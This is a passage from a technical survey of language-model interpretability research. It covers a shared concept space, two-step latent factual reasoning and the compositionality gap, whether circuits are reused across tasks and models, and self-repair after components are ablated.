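Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers outside J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for their names, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

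Another invited commentary addresses this limitation. In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, point out that the lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens. It may have no single direction for "sheepdog", and it has separate directions for "Dog" and "dog". They expect a better definition of the shared space to give clearer results.

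They also question whether J-space is one system. The model might have many useful representations that reach later circuits by separate mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The Jacobian lens selects directions that influence a model's later output, so it would tend to find widely used representations in either case. Gurnee and colleagues did identify attention heads that copy J-space information more faithfully than other information. Butlin and co-authors consider this the right kind of evidence but inconclusive, because the scores are averages and each head might carry only part of the space.

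Some operations are unaffected by the swapped concept even when it is clearly present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore use another representation of the language for writing, so circuits that depend on the same information do not necessarily read it from the same place.

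### What fails without the shared space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of J-space at once by deleting the ten most active directions at every token position, across a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the direction for any token that was among the ten most likely outputs in the normal run, so that the test would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

Accuracy on the two-step factual questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero in the strongest version, which covered the widest range of layers. Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. Performance stayed close to normal on judging sentiment, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of school and university subjects) and extracting answers from a passage.

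The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. They count one-step factual recall as automatic, but their results are mixed on this point. Sonnet 4.5 also scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer, whereas MMLU only requires it to choose one, so the model may need J-space to generate a fact but not to recognise it among several options. Some TriviaQA questions may also take more than one step. Multi-step recall clearly depends on J-space in this model, but the experiment doesn't show that one-step recall is independent of it.

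The model also got worse at translation, summarising and writing sonnets, which have no obvious chain of steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was much less affected when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in J-space.

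## Two-step answers with no detectable middle step

Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as a middle step in getting from Dallas to Austin, although its attribution graph also contained a direct connection between the two cities. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested how regularly models compute such a middle step. They collected 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, which a model can solve by applying $f$ to the input and then $g$ to the result. In one task, $f$ maps a film to its director and $g$ maps the director to a year of birth. Other tasks involve translating a word's opposite into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, with no description of the task.

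### The compositionality gap

A model may know that Elvis Presley recorded "Heartbreak Hotel" and that his year of birth is 1935, yet fail to get from the song to the year. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens. Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 for the GPT-3 models. It counts only questions for which the model gets both steps right separately:

$$\text{gap}=1-\frac{\text{both steps and the combined question right}}{\text{both steps right}}$$

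Suppose a model gets both steps right for 50 of 100 songs. For 20 of those 50, it also gives the right year when given only the title. The gap is $1-20/50=60\%$. The calculation leaves out the other 50 songs because the model lacks a fact it needs.

In Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

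| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helps less and less, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 405B did no better than the 70B model. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini have smaller gaps, but they write out their reasoning before they answer, so their results provide little evidence about what a model can do internally. The prompts also account for part of the gap, since a model has to infer both functions from the examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing the gap.

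These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do more without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, which leaves a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned unseen. The scores also include questions for which a model lacked one of the facts, so they are not compositionality gaps.

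Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) made the check on single facts stricter in *Composition Collapse* by requiring consistent answers to several phrasings. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters had equally stable knowledge but differed in how often they failed to combine two facts. Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. These samples are small, and the questions asked which of two events came first. A model can look up both dates in parallel, so success doesn't show that it can use one answer to find the next.

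### Two ways to reach an answer

To find out how models succeed, Khandelwal and Pavlick took examples where Llama 3 3B got both steps and the combined question right. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the middle answer's rank among all tokens. Their score is one divided by that rank, so a middle answer ranked hundredth scores 0.01. They kept the highest score for each example. Where a model could apply the two functions in either order, they looked for both possible middle answers.

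In the Spanish task, the middle step is easy to see. For a word like "bogus", the opposite, "authentic", becomes prominent before its Spanish translation, "auténtico". In the film task, the model gets from a title like *Cape Fear* to the director's birth year, 1942, with no detectable sign of the director, Martin Scorsese, in between. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first mechanism compositional and the second direct.

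Most examples either clearly show a middle step or clearly lack one, with the middle answer scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of them. Similar tasks can still differ. When the model adds a number and doubles the result, changing the number between 10 and 100 changes whether a middle value appears. Across tasks, a visible middle step was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2=0.22$), so direct answers are not simply failed attempts at composition.

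This makes it hard to predict a circuit from the structure of a task. The film question can be split into finding a director and finding a year of birth, but the model may answer it without using the circuits for either step. Testing the proposed hierarchy therefore requires evidence from inside the model for each task, even when the steps seem obvious.

### Tasks that a single shift can solve

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that they could largely predict the mechanism from the model's vectors for words. A model has an input vector $e_x$ for each token it reads and an output vector $u_y$ for each token it can predict. For each task, they looked for one constant vector $v$ that would lead from any input to its final answer:

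$$e_x+v\approx u_{g(f(x))}$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the shift $v$ on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked for a task, the weaker the signs of a middle step ($r^2=0.65$, with an average of 0.66 over five models). They suggest that a model treats a well-represented relation as a single unit, even if a person would divide it in two, and composes functions when it has no such unit.

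The correlation is based on only 12 tasks because the other six had too few usable examples. A constant shift may also fit some tasks simply because their answers are similar to one another. For example, directors' birth years are close together, so a shift that lands near a typical year will be roughly right for almost any film.

A middle step could also be present without being detected. Khandelwal and Pavlick use the logit lens to look for the first token of the director's name, but the model might represent Scorsese without making "Martin" a likely next word. With a different decoding method, the correlation fell to 0.30. They acknowledge that their tools recover only some of what a model represents, so "direct" means only that they found no middle step.

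For a causal check, they used pairs of tasks with the same first step, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish and into German. They took an activation from the German task at the point where the middle answer was most visible and inserted it while the model processed a different word in the Spanish task. If the activation carries the opposite of the German task's word, the model should favour the Spanish translation of that opposite.

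It did so to some extent. On average, the original Spanish answer's score fell by 0.95 and the expected new answer's score rose by 0.20. The German translation's score rose by 0.24, so the activation also carried either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. Effects were smaller in two tasks about companies, though larger in examples with a detectable middle step than in those without one. No other task in the set starts by finding a film's director, so the same check could not reveal an undetected representation of Scorsese.

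Longer questions cast further doubt on a fixed order of steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama, they could decode the final answer from layer 4.2 on average at the end of the prompt, but could decode the first middle answer only from layer 5.6 at the subject. They did not see this reversal in two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. The early answer might also be little more than a guess prompted by the wording, and Liu and colleagues compare it to intuition.

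### Why the second step fails

A model that knows both facts and computes the middle answer may still fail because it has too few layers left to use it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle answer, or bridge entity, is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of", since the model might not need the middle step to answer them.

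To read the activations, the researchers inserted them into another prompt that led the model to describe the entity they represented. At the last token of the first entity, such as "Imagine", this revealed the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

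Biran and colleagues suggest that the late layers may lack the facts needed for the second step. They tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the activation at one position in a late layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and insert the saved activation at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the information passes through some layers a second time.

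For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This shows that the model often had the information it needed and could produce the answer with more processing. But a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and a question counted as corrected if any one of them worked, so some corrections may be due to chance. The method also does not show which pair to use when the answer is unknown.

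Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that the middle answer can also compete with the final one. They tested Llama 2 7B on prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Because "spouse" comes after "mother", the activations at "mother" are the same as in "Mozart's mother is". The late layers at that position already promote "Maria", his mother's name.

In 568 questions about people, the right answer, here "Leopold", scored highest of three candidates in 52.3% of cases. The bridge entity, "Maria", scored highest in 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first step, Mozart's own wife "Constanze", in 5.3%. In the failures, the last position drew strongly on the late layers at "mother", around layer 28 of 32. This raised the score of "Leopold" a little, through the few layers that remained, but raised the score of "Maria" more. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*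 (2026) describes the same typical error in three newer models with one to two billion parameters, which answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

As a remedy, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou added a component that lets an early layer attend to the late layers after a first pass, and then ran the model again. With the component at layer 6, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. They trained the component on such questions but did not train the original model, so some of the gain may come from the training. A fairer comparison uses small models trained from scratch on sums of three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy without the component and 93.8% with it, while a two-layer model reached 92.5%.

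But a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro's two-step accuracy rose from 46% to 60% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. These filler tokens let a model compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't add layers.

### A two-step circuit that forms late

In *Hopping Too Late* and *Back Attention*, the researchers could not control which facts were in the models' training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. In the main experiment, 2,000 entities had 20 random relations each, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact individually, as well as some of the two-step combinations of 95% of the facts, about 7.2 combinations per fact.

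After 14,000 training steps, the model completed over 99% of its training examples correctly, but at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts it had already seen in other combinations. After about 50 times as much training, it completed almost all of these correctly too. Generalising long after fitting the training data is known as grokking.

Wang and colleagues patched activations at different points in training to trace what had changed. In the final circuit, the layers up to layer 5 find the bridge entity, and the layers above use it to find the answer. Before grokking, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity at layer 5, but changing the activation there hardly affected the answer. The model had apparently memorised each combination as a separate fact.

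They explain the change by the number of facts each solution has to store. Memorisation requires storing the 38,000 facts used in combinations plus about 274,000 combinations, or about 312,000 items. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the 38,000 facts, or 76,000 items. Training penalised large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. The change came earlier with a stronger penalty and with more combinations per fact, which supports this explanation.

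The circuit needs two copies of a fact because a standard transformer has different weights in every layer, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored in the lower ones. This also explains why the model never learned to combine the remaining 5% of facts, even after two million training steps. It found the bridge entity for these questions too, but training had not led it to store the second fact in the upper layers. When the researchers made layers share weights, the model did better on such questions.

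In this model, the second step resembles ordinary recall but doesn't reuse the same stored facts. A two-step circuit that looks like one recall circuit used twice may therefore be two separate circuits. When comparing two entities, however, the model looked up both values in the lower layers at the same time. It needed only one copy of the facts and succeeded even with facts it had never seen in a comparison.

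Later work finds similar limits. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that a model can use a new fact in the first position of a chain, but can use a fact in the second position only if it has already seen it there. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models the size of GPT-2 small did no better than chance on two-step questions about people whose facts had never been combined in training. This held for all nine variations of the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This fits the idea that ordinary training stores familiar facts where a second step can use them, though the experiment didn't look inside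 the models.

### The cost of chaining facts in one pass

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a transformer has to store to answer chained questions. The questions have $k$ steps and draw on $N$ entities and $R$ relations, such as "mother" or "wife". They prove that each design below can answer every such question correctly. $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

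| Design | Layers | Size of each token's vector | Width of each MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | $k$ | $O(k+\log N+\log R)$ | $O(NR)$ |
| Store all final answers with the entity | $k$ | $O(R^k\log N+k)$ | $O(R^k\log N)$ |
| Write out each middle answer | 1 | $O(R\log N+k)$ | $O(R\log N)$ |

In the lookup design, every layer has its own table of all $NR$ facts, the same kind of duplication that Wang and colleagues found in their trained model. The second design stores the answer to every possible chain in the entity's vector, and the layers only select among these answers. It could solve a two-step question without computing the bridge entity. But the number of answers grows quickly with the number of steps. With 10 relations, each entity needs 100 answers for two-step questions and 10,000 for four-step ones.

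Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a model answering in one pass faces a tradeoff between vector size and weight size. If the vectors are small, the attention and MLP weights must hold roughly as much information as a full table of facts. The weights can be small only if the vectors are large enough to hold the exponentially growing set of answers. For vectors of intermediate size, the proof gives only a loose bound.

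When a model writes out the middle answer, it needs only one copy of each fact for a chain of any length. The written answer becomes a new input token, and that token's vector contains the facts for the next step.

The proofs assume random facts and perfect accuracy, but real facts have regularities that a model can exploit. For example, a person's mother's husband is usually that person's father. In experiments with 2,048 entities, one-layer models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on chains of up to four steps with 16 relations, while one-layer models that answered directly did much worse as chains grew longer. Both one-pass designs use a layer for each step, so the direct models may have failed because they had too few layers as well as because they didn't write out the steps.

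## Whether circuits share parts across tasks and models

If large circuits contain smaller ones, the same small circuits should appear in many tasks. Researchers have found a lot of sharing, but some parts of a model contribute to almost everything it does, so finding them in two tasks does little to explain how the model does either one.

### The recipient-naming circuit in a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the recipient-naming circuit in a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after confirming that it names recipients with much the same circuit as GPT-2 small.

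Path patching showed that the two circuits use 32 attention heads between them and share 25 (78%). In both, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in the steps between detection and copying. When the model names a recipient, three S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers that name's score. In the colour task, three other heads carry information about the requested object to the last position, which steers the movers towards its colour.

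GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours in the question, so guessing at random among them would have scored about 33%. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

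The researchers had to know the right answer to make these changes, so the gain alone is weak evidence of reuse. Changing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1%, as expected, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence of reuse because the movers then paid less attention to the wrong colours and their effect on the logits roughly tripled, as expected from the recipient-naming circuit. The connection between the S-inhibition heads and the movers therefore still works in this task, even though the model normally makes no good use of it there.

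Merullo and colleagues note, however, that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17…" with a later year shares essentially nothing with the circuit it uses to name a recipient.

### Combining circuits that edit strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) chose tasks that clearly build on one another. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of activations that preserved the model's output.

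The circuits for three operations could also copy. The circuit for repeating a string twice copied correctly in 90% of tests, the one for "echo" (repeating only the last symbol) in 83%, and the one for swapping in 65%. The copying circuit could hardly do any of these three operations. This would be expected if the larger circuits contained the smaller copying circuit.

The circuits overlap less than their behaviour suggests. Each of the other circuits contains only 42–57% of the copying circuit, though Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in them. In some cases the overlap is still greater than chance. The reversing circuit contains 57% of the copying circuit, while a random set of the same size, 16% of the model's activations, would contain about 16% of it.

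They also merged pairs of circuits. On echo, the repeating circuit scored 6% and the reversing circuit 0%, but the two merged scored 78%. The merged swapping and reversing circuits scored 33% on moving the first symbol to the end, which neither did well alone. Merged circuits got worse at their original operations, with the first pair's score on reversing falling from 96% to 10%. The full model had learned echo in training, and a merged circuit keeps more of that model than either part does, so it may include enough of the existing echo circuit to perform the task. If so, the result doesn't show that the model builds echo out of repeating and reversing.

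### Measuring whether a circuit belongs to its task

Neither study establishes how much the circuits for two unrelated tasks share in the same model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in five models with two to four billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, recipient naming, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

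For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model mattered and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and entire MLP layers) and once with individual MLP neurons, then calculated three measures.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

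$$\text{reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing an equally large random set $R$ from the rest of the model:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{acc}(R\text{ removed})-\text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

The specificity gap compares the damage to task $A$ from removing its own circuit with the average damage to $A$ from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on $A$ after removing $B$'s circuit, then

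$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

As a made-up example, suppose a model gets every addition problem right. It scores 30% without its addition circuit, 80% without a random set of the same size, and 32% on average without another task's circuit. Necessity is $(80-30)/100=0.5$, so the circuit matters for addition. But removing it lowers accuracy by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 68 on average. The specificity gap is therefore only $70-68=2$ points, which means the other tasks' circuits matter for addition almost as much.

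The table shows the results for two methods of estimating importance, called EAP-IG and RelP, which often select different parts.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but have few neurons that recur across examples. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

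Recipient naming was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B's feature circuits, removing the 256 features shared by most examples did no harm, but removing each example's own most important features cut the right name's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example, which may explain the exception.

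### Why parts that serve every task are weak evidence

Most of the overlap between the component circuits comes from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks, half of the model's total. The other three are attention heads, one of which attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap is almost unavoidable. The top 10% of the model's 234 components contains 24 components, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many MLP blocks probably breaks the model for any task, which would make the specificity gap close to zero. A random control can't match the circuit because only two MLP blocks are left over. However, the Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more heads, and their gaps under EAP-IG are also below three points.

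If circuits form a hierarchy, tasks should share only the parts they both need. Induction heads, for example, should appear in the circuits for tasks that require copying and not in the others. A component that every task needs would appear in all the circuits even if no circuit were built from smaller ones. Two tasks can also share an MLP block without sharing a computation, since each block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. The neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

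Li and Subramani criticise Merullo and colleagues and Mondorf and colleagues for not separating shared algorithms from parts that every task needs. The criticism is fair for the 78% figure, although shared MLP blocks can't explain that figure because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. They also intervened on the S-inhibition heads to test a predicted effect on the mover heads, which can't be tested by measuring overlap alone. The tests on function induction heads were selective too, since the model mostly reverted to the ordinary answers without those heads.

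Some heads are as general as the MLP blocks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a few "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen models, typically in the first or second layer. Without them, a model often repeats one sentence when solving a math problem, and answers programming questions by testing whether a number is prime, regardless of what was asked. A search for shared heads would find these in almost any pair of tasks.

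Conversely, finding different sets of heads for two tasks does not prove that the tasks use separate circuits. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that make models reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets shared a core of heads that also worked for other kinds of relation.

A head shared by two tasks may not do the same thing in both. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models statements about which of three links between A, B and C were present, then asked about one link. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they changed an early activation so that the model read a different link from the one the instruction named. The same later heads then responded to different facts and influenced later parts of the model differently. One could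 still say that these heads perform a single function, fetching whichever fact the task requires. Deciding between the two descriptions requires knowing what the heads compute, which a list of shared heads doesn't show.

### Separate parts for recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that recall and reasoning are largely separate. This is unexpected if multi-step reasoning builds on factual recall, because damage to the recall circuits should then usually harm reasoning too. They compared activity in Qwen2.5 7B on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and selected the layers, heads and neurons that responded more to one kind. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random parts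 lowered both by 2%.

By Li and Subramani's measure, the specificity gap is $15-3=12$ points for recall and $14-2=12$ for reasoning, well above their 0.7 for whole components and well below their 29.4 for neurons. The two results are compatible because Li and Subramani selected parts by importance, whereas Fartale and colleagues looked for parts that behave differently in the two tasks, which tends to leave out whatever both tasks need. The model might have a large set of shared parts and a few specialised ones.

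The evidence for the separation is also weak. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a gap of 12 points is about four questions. The abstract describes a consistent pattern across Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the experiments use only one Qwen model. The abstract also places reasoning in deeper layers, although two of the three layers that consistently favoured reasoning were layers 1 and 2.

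The reasoning questions don't test the hierarchy very well either. One example states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so the question supplies every fact the model needs, including the answer. Others are puzzles about unfamiliar languages, chosen so that recall would not help. Finding separate circuits for these questions would not show that two-step recall can work without the circuits for single facts.

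### The same tasks in different models

Findings from one model are more useful if other models solve the task in the same way. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The tasks were recipient naming, completing a range of years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person in the prompt lives in.

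For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by what they attend to, removed one group at a time and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The table shows the group with the largest effect and the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Task heads" are heads with the attention pattern Xu expected for that task.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
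| Naming the recipient | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name-mover heads (−18) |
| Range of years | Task heads (−69) | Task heads (−1) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Sequence | Task heads (−38) | Task heads (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
| Person's city | Filtered task heads (−16) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 cells depend on the same attention pattern to the same degree. This is a weak criterion, because two effects are rarely exactly equal. On the question about a person's city, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads and lose similar amounts of accuracy without them. Some of the other effects are hard to interpret. For example, OLMo's task heads for sequences are all in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused an average drop of 58 points.

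The models differ most clearly in recipient naming. Removing the previous-token heads nearly eliminated the ability in Pythia but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. OLMoE often output a word that wasn't a name, so removing these heads may have made it output a name more often without making it more likely to pick the right one of the two.

A matching attention pattern does not show that a head helps, either. When Xu first removed the five Pythia heads with the expected pattern, accuracy on the city question rose from 49% to 86%. Most of these heads attended mainly to the start of the text. Xu then excluded such heads to get the filtered group in the table.

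The OLMoE results suggest a hierarchy, because previous-token heads matter most in three of the four tasks. These heads don't seem to be needed for every task, since removing them improved recipient naming. Xu suggests that models like OLMoE, which use only some of their parameters for each token, build larger circuits on top of these heads. But the study includes only one such model, and on the range of years, removing these heads did barely more damage than removing the task heads, which lowered the score by 5 points.

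### Stable steps, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found much more agreement between models. They traced the recipient-naming circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The functions of individual heads changed during training. In the smallest model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. As heads lost a function, other heads began to perform it.

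The steps of the circuit changed much less than the heads. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kind of head. For example, a step would score 60% if removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers did 60% as much damage as removing the input from all earlier heads. Scores were generally above 50% throughout training, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. The models differed in some details, such as whether duplicate-token heads took part.

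Results differ sharply from Xu's even within the Pythia family. Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover and copy-suppression heads perform most of the last step, whereas Xu found that removing the name movers from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points. But Xu selected heads by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues also required them to pass a test of their function and to help with the task. Backup heads may also have hidden some of the damage in Xu's test. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model's output favored the wrong name, so the later steps of the familiar circuit do matter in Pythia 1B.

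Xu's results may therefore partly reflect differences in which step is easiest to disrupt, rather than a different algorithm in each model. They are still a reason not to assume that a circuit found in one model family works the same way in another. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family, whose models share their architecture and training data, and caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of test prompts, compared with the 99.3% that Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured. The prompts or the scoring must differ enough to affect the result, which makes comparisons with the original circuit less certain.

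Attention heads vary somewhat between training runs even when the architecture and data stay the same. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026) trained small GPT-style models from different random starting points and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was close to 1 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Within the deeper layers, the less stable heads also tended to be more important to the model.

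Training with a form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the heads much more stable. The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did. The models had at most 124 million parameters, and two heads with different attention patterns could still play equivalent roles. Even so, Bali and colleagues give a reason to compare circuits by what their parts do, because matching heads can be hard to find even between two models of the same design.

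## Why larger hierarchies are hard to trace

The clearest example of one circuit containing another comes from GPT-2 small, and the evidence is weaker for larger circuits and newer models. Those models may contain fewer such hierarchies, but the methods for finding them are also less reliable. One method is to disable a smaller circuit and see how the larger one fails, but in a large model several things can make this test misleading.

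### Other components compensate for a missing one

The backup heads in the recipient-naming circuit are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for some of the damage from an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond.

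For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the top answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

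Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. The amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. Sometimes the right token's logit even rose.

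Possibly 30% of this repair requires no response from any other head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's overall size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The factor then falls to $S'$, and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head whose output no later component reads,

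$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$, which is less than half of the expected drop of 0.5.

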